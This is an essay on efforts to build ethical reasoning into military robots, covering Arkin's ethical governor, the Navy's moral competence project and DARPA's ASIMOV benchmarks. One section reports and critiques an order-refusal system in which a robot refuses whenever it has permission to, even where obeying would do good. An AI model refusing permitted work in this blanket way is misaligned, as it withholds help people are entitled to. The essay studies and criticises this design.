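2. The robot must be sure enough of its target. Its perception software labels what it detects, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty, λ. This must reach a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot can try to get a better look.
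3. Every prohibition in `C_Forbidden` must be false.
4. At least one obligation in `C_Obligate` must be true.
5. The robot must have a way of attacking that does not cause too much collateral damage for the importance of the target.

The fourth check holds the robot to a stricter rule than a soldier in one respect. The laws of war allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter but seldom require it, whereas Arkin's robot may fire only if its orders oblige it to. If all the checks succeed, however, the robot attacks, with no option to spare someone it could lawfully kill.

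For the fifth check, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries all the positions from which the weapon would work, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the damage to people and buildings from each of the rest. It keeps the position with the least damage and checks whether a table permits that much. The table has five levels of military necessity. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the damage is too great, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it forbids the attack.

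### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs along a set flight path. It may attack enemy troops, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". The area has no known important targets, so the team sets military necessity at 2.

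In the second zone, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The controller, which the team has set to attack every enemy it identifies, proposes to fire.

The drone has identified the convoy with enough certainty, so the governor next checks the prohibitions. None applies, because the convoy is inside the kill zone and is neither a hospital nor cultural property. One obligation is to engage enemy convoys, so the obligation check also succeeds.

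The governor now searches for a proportionate attack. The team assumed that the GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and damages buildings within 500 feet. The governor rejects one release position because the hospital would be within that radius, and others because the bomb would damage the apartment building. It eventually finds a position from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill whoever is in the taxi. The governor allows this attack because the table permits low collateral damage at level 2.

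The demonstration shows how the governor chooses a weapon, but its result is not a judgement about a real attack, because the team made up the weapon statistics and the table. The governor starts with the most powerful weapon and stops at the first that gives an acceptable result, so it never tries the Hellfires. By the team's figures, the Hellfires endanger civilians only within 20 feet, while the bomb endangers them within 2,000 feet. Each missile has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If those chances are independent, all four together have about a 59% chance.

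Arkin wanted the governor to follow what the philosopher Michael Walzer called double intention. This principle requires an attacker to avoid aiming at civilians and also to try to reduce the danger to them, even at some disadvantage to the attacker. A lower chance of destroying an unimportant convoy seems a fair example of such a disadvantage, but the algorithm has no means of making this trade-off.

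In another scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the drone does not fire. The scenario works well as a demonstration because many people would feel that attacking a funeral is wrong, but the formula contains nothing about funerals. This constraint would protect the same soldiers even if they were loading mortars among the graves, but not if they were burying a comrade in an open field.

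### Guilt and responsibility

The governor acts before an attack, and Arkin's team added a second component, the ethical adaptor, to respond when an attack has gone wrong. The adaptor keeps a running total that the team calls guilt. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing, and that the word refers only to a number that changes what the robot does. They chose guilt over emotions such as shame because guilt is about a particular act, so it can lead to a change in behaviour.

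After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the difference is larger than a set tolerance, it adds to its guilt according to a formula adapted from a psychological model:

`Guilt = a × (β − θ)`

Here β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold for the individual robot, and a is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. To calculate β, the robot multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds up the results. Each type of weapon has its own guilt limit, with lower limits for more destructive weapons. Once guilt exceeds a weapon's limit, the robot can't use that weapon for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches an overall maximum, `Max_guilt`, the robot can't use lethal force at all, but it may still do reconnaissance.

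In the team's example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. The weights are 1 for each civilian death, 50 for a misjudgement of civilian casualties beyond what the mission allows, and 25 for the same misjudgement about buildings. The mission is of medium importance, so the scaling factor is 0.75:

`0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75`

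This exceeds the limit for bombs, so the helicopter continues with missiles. Its next attack also kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and all the weapons shut down.

As with the convoy, the team chose the numbers arbitrarily, but they show what the adaptor measures. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points, and the faulty predictions contribute the other 56.25. Had the helicopter predicted both deaths correctly, its own check would have added no guilt, although a human could still have added some by criticising it. The adaptor is therefore mostly a way of disarming a robot whose predictions have become unreliable, which is a useful safety feature whether or not it is described in terms of guilt.

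The last component, the responsibility advisor, advises the operator before a mission about the responsibility that comes with using the robot. The governor permits no lethal force until someone has accepted that responsibility. An operator may be able to override the guilt mechanism and rearm the robot, but must explicitly take responsibility and face an outside review. Arkin hoped that building accountability into the machine this way would narrow the responsibility gap.

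*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems in general can leave better records than soldiers acting under stress, because they can log what information they considered and which options they rejected. The governor's log might help an investigator, since it can show exactly which constraint stopped an attack. But if the robot kills a farmer, the log may show only that `TargetDiscriminated` was true. The investigator would still need to find out why the robot mistook the farmer for a fighter.

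### Can the robot tell who is a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, criticised Arkin mainly on the grounds that robots lack sensors and software that can reliably tell civilians from combatants. He argued that better hardware alone would not solve the problem, because there is no adequate definition of a civilian to program. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who are not combatants and leaves the rest to common sense. A robot would also need to understand people's intentions, for example whether a man with his arms half raised is surrendering.

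Arkin conceded much of this. Arkin and colleagues say that their work assumes accurate identification of targets, which they call "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They had made this assumption from the start. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) reproduced a list of the "daunting problems" that Arkin had named in his first technical report. The list included turning the laws of war into a form that machines can use and assigning responsibility clearly, but not telling soldiers from civilians.

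Arkin replied that machines should eventually do this better than people too. They process data faster, can carry more kinds of sensors, and can combine views from many places through a military network. A robot can hold its fire and investigate until the level of certainty is high enough.

The first part of this reply is stronger for objects than for people. More cameras will help a robot to recognise a tank. They may also show that a man has a rifle, but not whether he is an insurgent or a shepherd guarding his animals. The second part depends on the threshold, τ. Suppose it is 95% and the robot's estimates of its own certainty are accurate. Then up to one in 20 of the people it attacks as combatants may be civilians. A higher threshold makes the robot safer but lets it fight less often, so the army using it would be under pressure to lower the threshold. And if the robot's estimates are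 wrong, as they may well be in a place unlike any it has trained on, no threshold offers much protection.

Sharkey's objection is stronger in some settings than in others. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. A system might identify warships at sea very well but insurgents in a market very badly. Engineers have also made great progress in image recognition since Arkin's project ended. Yet the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that lawyers and technical experts still had much to discuss about uncertain targets at a symposium in May 2025.

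### Is proportionality a calculation?

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that no program could replace human judgement of proportionality. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances. Applying that test takes experience and moral sense as well as data about blast radii, and the circumstances vary too much for programmers to cover them beforehand.

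In Arkin's design, people decide how important the target is, the robot predicts the damage, and a table connects the two. This has precedent, since the US military already uses software to estimate collateral damage, and its commanders limit the number of civilian deaths they will risk without approval from their superiors. A machine can also compare hundreds of weapon release positions in a moment, which no pilot can do.

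But the governor is then applying a judgement about proportionality that a person had already made. Whoever filled in the table decided that an unimportant convoy justified "low" collateral damage, and the robot only found that the taxi fell into that category. That judgement can go out of date. If the soldiers were abandoning their vehicles and fleeing, destroying the convoy would matter less, and a commander who saw this might call off the attack, but the robot would keep using the number 2 until a person changed it. So Human Rights Watch seems right that the governor doesn't judge proportionality. Whether it needs to do so depends on how quickly its orders go out of date and whether anybody can reach it to correct them.

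### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections in 2015 that better technology could not remove. The first is that moral judgement can't be codified. However long a list of moral rules is, a person with good judgement will sometimes see that following it would be wrong. If so, a machine that can only follow a list can't have good moral judgement.

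In his technical report, Arkin uses the term "bounded morality" for the limited set of rules that apply in war, and he never claimed to have codified morality as a whole. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic he used for these rules "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". Arkin and colleagues suggest that health care or close relationships between people and robots would need deeper reasoning.

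This is a good reply for some rules. A ban on bombing hospitals is explicit, and a robot with an accurate map could probably obey it better than a tired pilot. But the laws of war also contain less explicit terms like "excessive", and soldiers sometimes do right by doing more than the law requires. Walzer discusses George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running while holding up his trousers. A robot with Orwell's orders and Arkin's governor would have shot the man, because nothing in the law protected him.

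Human Rights Watch likewise thought compassion an important check on killing. Arkin and colleagues accepted that some people would see its absence from their robot as a serious deficit, and hoped to model it more directly. They also argued that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that strictly obeys them shows compassion towards civilians and the wounded. That may be true of the robot's effects on those groups, but strict obedience to the laws of war would not have protected the man with the trousers.

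For their second objection, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who obeys every rule. Many of us would still think it wrong to send him into battle, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argue that it is also wrong to give a robot the decision to kill, because a robot kills for no reasons at all.

This argument is harder to assess. Arkin measures success by violations of the law, and a civilian whose life the governor saves has little reason to object to the robot's motives. The comparison with the racist is also imperfect, since he disturbs us partly because of his hatred, which a robot doesn't have. The argument carries more weight for the soldiers whom the robot may lawfully kill. If they are owed a decision by someone who can grasp what killing them means, improving the software won't meet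 that obligation.

### What Arkin came to claim

In *The Case Against Robotic Warfare*, a 2012 response to Arkin, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens agreed that if armies are going to use autonomous weapons, the weapons ought to behave ethically. But he argued that even if a robot would commit fewer crimes than a soldier, that is not a sufficient reason to develop it.

I think the gap he identified is real. The 2006 survey could just as well support better training, shorter tours of duty or firmer officers, and Arkin's project didn't compare robots with any of these. But critics still have to address the possibility that such weapons would save civilians. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* complains that most supporters of a ban don't acknowledge this possibility, and considers Arkin's argument for it by far the most compelling.

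Arkin claimed less than either side sometimes suggests. Shortly before his book came out, he wrote that he was "not an advocate for war or the use of robots as weapons of war". He thought roboticists should make armed robots obey the law because he believed such robots were largely inevitable, but he accepted that public debate might end in a ban. In later articles he supported a moratorium until researchers could show that the weapons met his standard. He also confined his claim to narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, in which robots would work beside soldiers without replacing them. Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin* lists a 2019 proposal for regulating autonomous weapons that he co-wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for a ban.

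He has also come closer to his critics' view that the law is not enough. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, acknowledge that the laws of war leave out moral concerns that a soldier might act on. In their example, a soldier attacked by child soldiers may lawfully shoot them, but ought to consider whether there is another way.

### From simulation to the field

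Every demonstration in the Army project took place in simulation. The simulator supplied the software with facts about the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, so the tests showed that the governor could apply its rules to correct information. They could not show how it would perform when a camera lens was dirty or a person's clothes were misleading. The team also did not compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations, although Arkin's hypothesis was about that comparison.

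Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department meant to use the system, "if ever". No live weapon is publicly known to carry it. Arkin's laboratory adapted the governor for health care, where a robot might help patients and their carers get along, but the military version has remained a design on paper and a set of videos. Arkin returned to the subject in 2025 with colleagues from Penn State and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They illustrated their method with the same convoy, parked between the same hospital, apartment building and taxi, and again proposed to test the weapon in simulation.

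## The Navy's project on moral competence in robots

Arkin's software applied rules that lawyers and commanders had already written. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the 2008 report on military robots, began funding work on situations that such rules don't settle. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, explained the aim in WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*. He said that rules of engagement and the laws of war are explicit, but that people also face grey areas in which they rely on "moral common sense". In an undated set of slides, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he used the term "point solutions" for existing software that encodes such rules, and said it had nothing like general moral competence.

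The office awarded $7.5 million over five years, according to Tucker's Defense One article *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014). That is 25 times what the Army had paid for Arkin's project. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the team. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studied how people make moral judgements, and Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, worked on formal logic. Yale and Georgetown were also partners, but their role seems to have been small. Rensselaer's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) names one consultant from each, Joshua Knobe at Yale and John Mikhail at Georgetown.

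According to its Tufts University web page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, the project aims to identify the "logical, cognitive, and social underpinnings" of human moral competence, model them in encounters between people and robots, and demonstrate new ways for robots to reason and act ethically.

Bello had worked on this research himself. He and Bringsjord published together on ethically correct robots in 2006, and Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, lists two papers from 2015 that they wrote with others. Bello therefore helped frame both the sponsor's question and the researchers' question.

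### What the researchers meant by moral competence

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides moral competence into four parts: a system of norms and the language to discuss them, moral thought and emotion, moral decision and action, and moral communication. In an interview for Brown's news service (Stacey, 2014), Malle described a case in which a robot might need all four. A cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine, and the robot can't reach the doctor who would have to approve it.

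The robot has to work out which norms apply. It should relieve pain but also respect the limits of a prescription. People usually manage this without conscious effort, because they have learned to associate norms with places, roles and situations. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* gives the example of punching another person, which is acceptable only in certain roles or situations. The researchers therefore treated norms as a network in which the context activates some norms and not others, rather than as a single list that applies everywhere.

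The robot needs a moral vocabulary to talk about norms. Malle's group collected moral words from thesauruses, systems of basic English and everyday conversation, then tried to arrange them in a hierarchy that a computer could store efficiently.

For moral judgement, the group began translating its psychological theory of blame into a form that software could use. If a nurse forgot to order the morphine, for example, how much blame she deserves depends on what she knew and intended, what her duties were, and whether acting differently would have spared the patient the pain. To judge the last of these, the robot has to reason about something that didn't happen.

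The robot must then act and be able to justify its action to the patient or the doctor, or apologise. Malle expected this to require many connected processes rather than one algorithm, and he called it a "grave mistake" to look for a single moral module in a brain or a robot. The team planned to combine the processes in DIARC, an existing software architecture that links a robot's perception, language, reasoning and movement.

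The framework describes "the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another", and Malle and Scheutz explicitly declined to define "true" moral competence. This gave the team something to measure, since psychologists can study what people expect. But by this standard, a robot that met the expectations of a cruel community would count as competent. In an army, the relevant community might be a single unit, and the 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq showed how far a unit's norms can fall short of what the law requires.

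### How a robot decides whether to refuse an order

Most respondents to the Army project's opinion survey had wanted autonomous robots to be able to refuse unethical orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a simple version of this ability. They listed five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. If the order is to walk forward, the robot has to establish:

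1. Knowledge: whether it knows how to walk.
2. Capacity: whether it is physically able to walk.
3. Goal priority and timing: whether it can walk now, or is busy with something else.
4. Social role and obligation: whether the speaker has the authority to give the order.
5. Normative permissibility: whether walking forward would violate a principle.

Earlier robots could usually refuse only for ignorance or inability. Researchers in machine ethics had worked on the fifth condition separately, and Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system that could handle all five and give the right excuse for each.

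They expressed the fourth and fifth conditions in a rule. Let α stand for the robot and φ for what someone wants it to achieve:

`obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)`

In words, the robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and does not have permission to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from social roles. A supervisor's wishes create obligations, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. Permission to leave something undone comes, in this system, from a single principle about safety:

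`unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α : per(α, ¬φ)`

If an action is unsafe, every agent has permission not to do it. An action counts as unsafe if it could harm anyone, including the robot.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a raised surface. A person tells it to walk forward. The language software interprets this as a wish for the robot to move one metre, and since the person is a supervisor, the robot has an obligation to do so. The robot has no information yet about any danger, so it adopts the goal. The walking program then switches on the sonar sensors, which detect no support ahead. The attempt fails, and the robot says that it can't comply for that reason.

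When the person repeats the order, the robot already has the fact `ahead(noSupport)` among its beliefs. From this it infers that moving a metre could harm it, that the action is therefore unsafe, and that it has permission not to move. It never adopts the goal, and it objects that walking would be unsafe. Unlike the first refusal, which followed a failed attempt, this one came from the rule about permissibility.

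The person then promises to catch the robot. The rule linking the edge to harm allows exceptions, and the promise creates one. When the person gives the order a third time, the robot walks.

None of the rules Briggs and Scheutz published checks whether the promise to catch the robot is true, so a supervisor could make it fall by lying. In a tabletop test, the laboratory would lose one Nao robot, but in the field a commander could make a robot drop its objection by saying that a building was empty.

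The permissibility rule is also very cautious, because the robot refuses whenever it is permitted to, without weighing the harm against the good that obeying would do. Most human rescuers would drag a man from a burning house even if dragging might injure him, but a rescue robot ordered to do so would refuse until someone supplied an exception.

Briggs and Scheutz called the demonstration a proof of concept and planned proper trials, including one in which people would order a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans. A later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), argued that the way a robot phrases a refusal matters as well as its decision to refuse. It still described the dialogues such robots could manage as rudimentary.

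### Proving that an action is permissible

Bringsjord wanted robots to have more powerful reasoning than this. In his design, every decision first goes through a very fast check with simple logic, partly inspired by Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! If the check flags a moral problem, the robot starts slower, more elaborate reasoning. He argued that no finite set of rules could anticipate every scenario in what he called "the world of war".

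The main tool for the slower stage is a formal language called DCEC*, the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus. "Deontic" refers to obligation and permission, "cognitive" to what agents know and believe, and an event calculus records what happens and when. Engineers write the robot's duties and its information about the situation as formulas. A program called a theorem prover then searches for a chain of valid steps from those formulas to a conclusion, such as that the robot is permitted to take a certain action.

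Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute illustrated the need for this with a robot medic that finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone. Unless the robot applies traction, internal bleeding could kill him, but traction will cause him intense pain. A much simplified proof that the robot may go ahead could start from these premises:

1. The robot ought to save a wounded soldier's life if it can.
2. It must not cause severe pain, except where this is the only way to save the person's life.
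3. Traction is the only way to save this soldier's life, and the robot can apply it.

The first and third premises imply that the robot ought to apply traction, and the second and third imply that the ban on causing pain doesn't apply. In standard deontic logic, anything obligatory is also permissible, so the robot may apply traction. The robot could also show a doctor each step of this reasoning afterwards, which a trained neural network can't easily do.

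A proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. The second premise depends on a person having already decided how pain compares with death, and the third depends on the robot's diagnosis, much as Arkin's governor depended on correct identification of the target. The robot also has a harder problem, because it was carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it found the Marine. To prove that stopping is permissible, it would need a premise about how many patients the delay might kill, and it may have no way to find out.

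Time is another difficulty, because no general procedure can settle every question in logics this expressive, and a prover may search indefinitely without finding a proof or a refutation. A robot beside a bleeding man needs a rule for when to stop searching and what to do then.

The RAIR Lab worked on the related problem of conflicting obligations. Other researchers had shown that a robot with a very simple ethical program could hesitate between two people in danger and save neither. In the laboratory's simulator, PAGI World, a robot must give health packs to injured soldiers but has only one pack for two soldiers. The robot detects the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If that would satisfy its obligations well enough, it divides the pack. Otherwise it chooses one soldier. This avoids the worst result, which is helping neither, but someone still has to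 decide what counts as "well enough".

Another demonstration used robots with a simulated desire for revenge. One gave in to it, while the other resisted because its logic classified the act as contrary to its better judgement. The laboratory applied the idea to a robot that takes an enemy soldier prisoner and must not hurt him even if it "wants" to. This is interesting as a model of human weakness of will, but it is an odd safeguard for prisoners, because engineers could simply leave out the desire for revenge. Arkin had counted the lack of such emotions among a robot's main advantages over a soldier.

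### How people judge machines that choose who dies

Malle studied what people expect of machines in moral dilemmas. In 2015 he, Scheutz and three colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants read about a train in a coal mine that has lost its brakes while carrying four miners. A repairman can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner, or do nothing and let the four die. For some participants, the story had a repair robot instead of the repairman.

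About 70% of participants accepted the sacrifice, but they judged the man and the robot differently. More people thought it wrong for the man to divert the train than to leave it alone, while the reverse was true for the robot. In an undated manuscript, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle compare these results with those of a follow-up. Participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

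| Study and agent | Thought diverting wrong | Thought not diverting wrong | Average blame for diverting | Average blame for not diverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, repairman | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
| 2015, robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |
| Follow-up, both agents combined | 36% | 16% | 41.6 | 21.5 |

For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 199 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 60 cents each. They changed the story so that hitting the single miner slows the train down, which makes his death a means of saving the others rather than a side effect, as it had been in the earlier story. In this version, the difference between man and robot disappeared.

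This change matters for weapons because the laws of war never allow an attacker to kill civilians as a means but sometimes permit their deaths as a side effect. The experiment tentatively suggests that people hold machines and humans to the same standard when the death is a means. Scheutz and Malle were cautious about this. Some people may have read the earlier story as a case of means too, and the new one put more stress on saving lives. The order of the questions also affected the answers. When people judged the robot first, 33% thought it wrong for the robot to divert the train, compared with 24% when they judged the man first.

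*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), which became a book chapter in 2019, moved the scenario from the mine to a military strike. In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that could launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would put a child's life at risk, while cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Of those asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% of those asked about the drone. Among participants who made moral judgements, more than 80% said the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine.

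However, they blamed humans and machines differently depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled. The researchers think this is because people see a pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, which can justify what the pilot does, but less readily see a machine that way.

The result is better evidence of how the public would react to a strike than of how a drone should decide. A majority of 80% does not make the strike right, and participants in an online survey are not well placed to judge whether it would be proportionate.

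*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reported three more studies of the dilemma with four lives against one, and people again judged robots differently from humans. They seemed to be imagining a mechanical robot, so the results may not apply to one that looks human. The paper summarised the pattern as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action, which is a stronger claim than the 2015 blame ratings support. The robot in the 2015 study still received more blame for diverting the train (40) than for leaving it alone (29), and only the judgements of wrongness were reversed.

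Other researchers have also found that people expect AI to make more utilitarian choices than humans. But in experiments on end-of-life care, with 5,837 participants in all, people approved less of an AI doctor that withdrew life support than of a human doctor who did the same. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive or gave a lethal injection. It therefore seems unlikely that people judge machines by a single, separate standard.

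In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a chapter with the same title as the earlier manuscript, Malle and Scheutz (2021) concluded that machines will have to be designed to explain their decisions if people are to accept them. People grant a human decision-maker some justification because they can imagine what that person went through, but they can't do this for a machine. The advice is reasonable for a robot that decides well, but convincing explanations would also make a robot's bad decisions easier to accept.

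### Could research on rescue robots end up in weapons?

Most of the project's public examples involved helping people. WORLD reported that the project would focus on tasks such as search and rescue, firefighting and first response. Malle described a robot in earthquake rubble that hears two faint voices, a child's and an older adult's, and has to choose which to follow. Discussing machines that care for people and are increasingly able to make decisions, he said that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical".

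Bello made a similar case to Tucker, arguing that even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. He said that self-driving cars were already legal in several American states while researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics, and he did not want the military to fall behind in the same way. This is a notable admission from a Navy funder, since it implies that self-driving cars had raised the problem before military robots did.

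He told Tucker that most of the systems he had in mind were for rescue and medicine, but that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table". His slides go further, listing surveillance and reconnaissance alongside disaster relief and medical robots as uses of interest, and describing software that would represent the mental states of adversaries as well as teammates. In them, he says the motive for research on moral cognition is that it "responds directly" to the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

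The slides also contain evidence for a more innocent reading. Bello wrote that there was no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force, and that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion. A directive on weapons could well prompt a funder to study how machines might behave better in general. Still, if a sponsor justifies a project by a weapons policy, the project's purpose is connected to weapons, whatever its first applications are.

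The researchers' own work also dealt with war. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's robot medic saves lives, but on a battlefield and for one side. Malle and Scheutz moved from a scenario about a runaway train to one about a missile strike, and their 2021 chapter appeared in an Oxford University Press book on lethal autonomous weapons. Studying how people judge such weapons is different from building them, and the findings could help critics as much as armies. Scheutz and Malle also had a good reason not to treat weapons as a separate category. They noted that a driverless car, though unarmed, can still face a choice about whom to hit.

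Noel Sharkey, who had criticised Arkin's governor, accepted that a robot might usefully schedule help for wounded soldiers. He doubted that such a robot would be moral, because it would follow a designer's idea of ethics without caring about anyone. He worried most that the military might extend such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill, which he told Tucker would be "deeply troubling".

The system for refusing orders could be adapted for armed robots with few technical changes. A robot running the system as Briggs and Scheutz wrote it would refuse to shoot anyone, because shooting harms people. An army that wanted an armed version would have to replace the safety principle with one that allowed harm to enemy fighters, but it could keep the software for understanding orders, checking the speaker's authority and explaining a refusal. The team also planned to release much of its reasoning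 and language software as open source, so the team would have had little control over who made that change.

In practice, a Nao that stops at the edge of a table is far from a working weapon. An armed robot would still need to tell fighters from civilians, and nothing in the project was designed to do that. Adding the ability to refuse might even make an existing weapon less dangerous. It is therefore fair to say that the team was not building weapons, but it would not be fair to say that its results had no bearing on them, and Bello never claimed that.

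Weapons programmes could also benefit without using the project's code. Tucker suggested that if researchers showed robots could do "moral math", even in a limited form, the public might feel less anger and mistrust about armed unmanned vehicles. A demonstration with a medical robot could have that effect on people who do not know that the armed vehicles run different software.

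## DARPA's ASIMOV programme to measure ethical difficulty

The Army and Navy projects tried to give robots some moral ability, but neither produced an agreed test to measure it. In January 2024, DARPA invited contractors to develop such a test in its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The agency wanted benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) for autonomous weapon systems. Some scores would show how ethically difficult a proposed use of a weapon is, and others how ready a particular weapon is for that use. The programme does not build weapons or artificial moral agents, and DARPA refused to pay for developing the software that contractors would test.

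DARPA started with weapons because it considered lethal ones the most demanding use of autonomy and thought they would set the highest bar for any test. In the same passage, it called driverless cars and language models "first-mover civil applications", with plenty of training data and fairly controlled surroundings. The argument about difficulty has a limit, because even perfect compliance with the laws of war would not show that a machine could properly care for a patient who refuses medication.

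The "military operational values" in the programme's name are the principles and standards that guide military personnel during operations. DARPA confined the work to doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated", and made adherence to the commander's intent a central concern. This leaves out judgements that are not on any list, such as Orwell's decision not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. A weapon that held fire in the same situation might be marked down for ignoring its commander's intent.

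### Seven contracts and a two-year timetable

DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors in December. Three are large arms manufacturers or parts of them: Lockheed Martin, the research centre of RTX (formerly Raytheon) and the American subsidiary of Saab, which co-leads its team with MIT. The others are CoVar, Kitware, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in that university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences, leads the Australian project, which includes psychologists and engineers from Arizona State University. In ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), he said that earlier debate had been general, whereas he aimed to evaluate "the specific ethical readiness of particular systems".

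The New Republic reported that DARPA had set aside $5 million for the programme in its 2024 budget request, with $22 million to follow in 2025. CoVar's contract alone is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). That is slightly more than the Navy awarded for its whole moral competence project.

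The plan had two phases of 12 months each. In the first, contractors would build their tests and a simulator to run them in, and DARPA would decide which contractors would continue. In the optional second phase, they would try harder scenarios and compare the simulator with data from real sensors. A government team would check the results independently. DARPA also planned a panel of outside technical experts and a group of advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications. It committed only to reviewing the input of these advisers, who would help define the tests, comment on how the teams broke military values into parts, and look at each round of results "from a human vantage point".

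CoVar won its contract in October 2024, so a full 24 months would end around October 2026. In January 2026, the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, contained no results and no information on whether the second phase had gone ahead. The agency had promised in 2024 that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but in its call it warned contractors to expect to need permission before publishing anything. Two papers, one from a team that includes Kitware and one from the University of New South Wales, do show what measuring ethics in this way involves.

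### From principles to things a simulator can record

DARPA modelled its scores on technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s and now run from 1 to 9. Engineers use them to agree on how mature a technology is. At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principle, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on real missions. DARPA wanted "autonomy readiness levels" to give military testers a similar common language, so that a weapon might rate 5 for one ethical principle and 8 for another.

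The comparison works less well for ethics than for hardware. A valve that has worked in one orbit will probably work in the next, but a drone's good behaviour over open desert is little evidence of how it would behave over a market. The drone's level therefore means little unless the scenario is reported with it. DARPA allowed for this by asking for the difficulty of each scenario as well as the performance of the weapon.

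DARPA also expected standards to bring wider acceptance of autonomous systems, in both civilian life and defence, and compared them with the standards that came before the spread of Bluetooth and wifi. Part of the purpose of the contractors' research was therefore to help these systems gain acceptance.

The principles are the US Defense Department's five for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors could not tell directly from a flight log whether a drone was "responsible", so they had to break each principle into smaller parts until they reached something measurable. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. It credits DARPA's funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's vocabulary, and its simulator comes from Duality AI, which announced that it was working with Kitware's ASIMOV team (Duality AI, 2025).

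The breakdown has four layers. The principles are at the top, followed by key attributes, such as object detection, and then desired behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task. The bottom layer consists of observables that a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The five principles have 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, and one part may count towards several principles.

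Some principles are easier to test in simulation than others. A simulator can record whether a drone broke off an attack, which is part of being "governable". But DARPA's example for "equitable" is whether developers took deliberate steps to reduce bias, which a simulated flight cannot show. Diller and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, such as not testing whether a hardware kill switch works.

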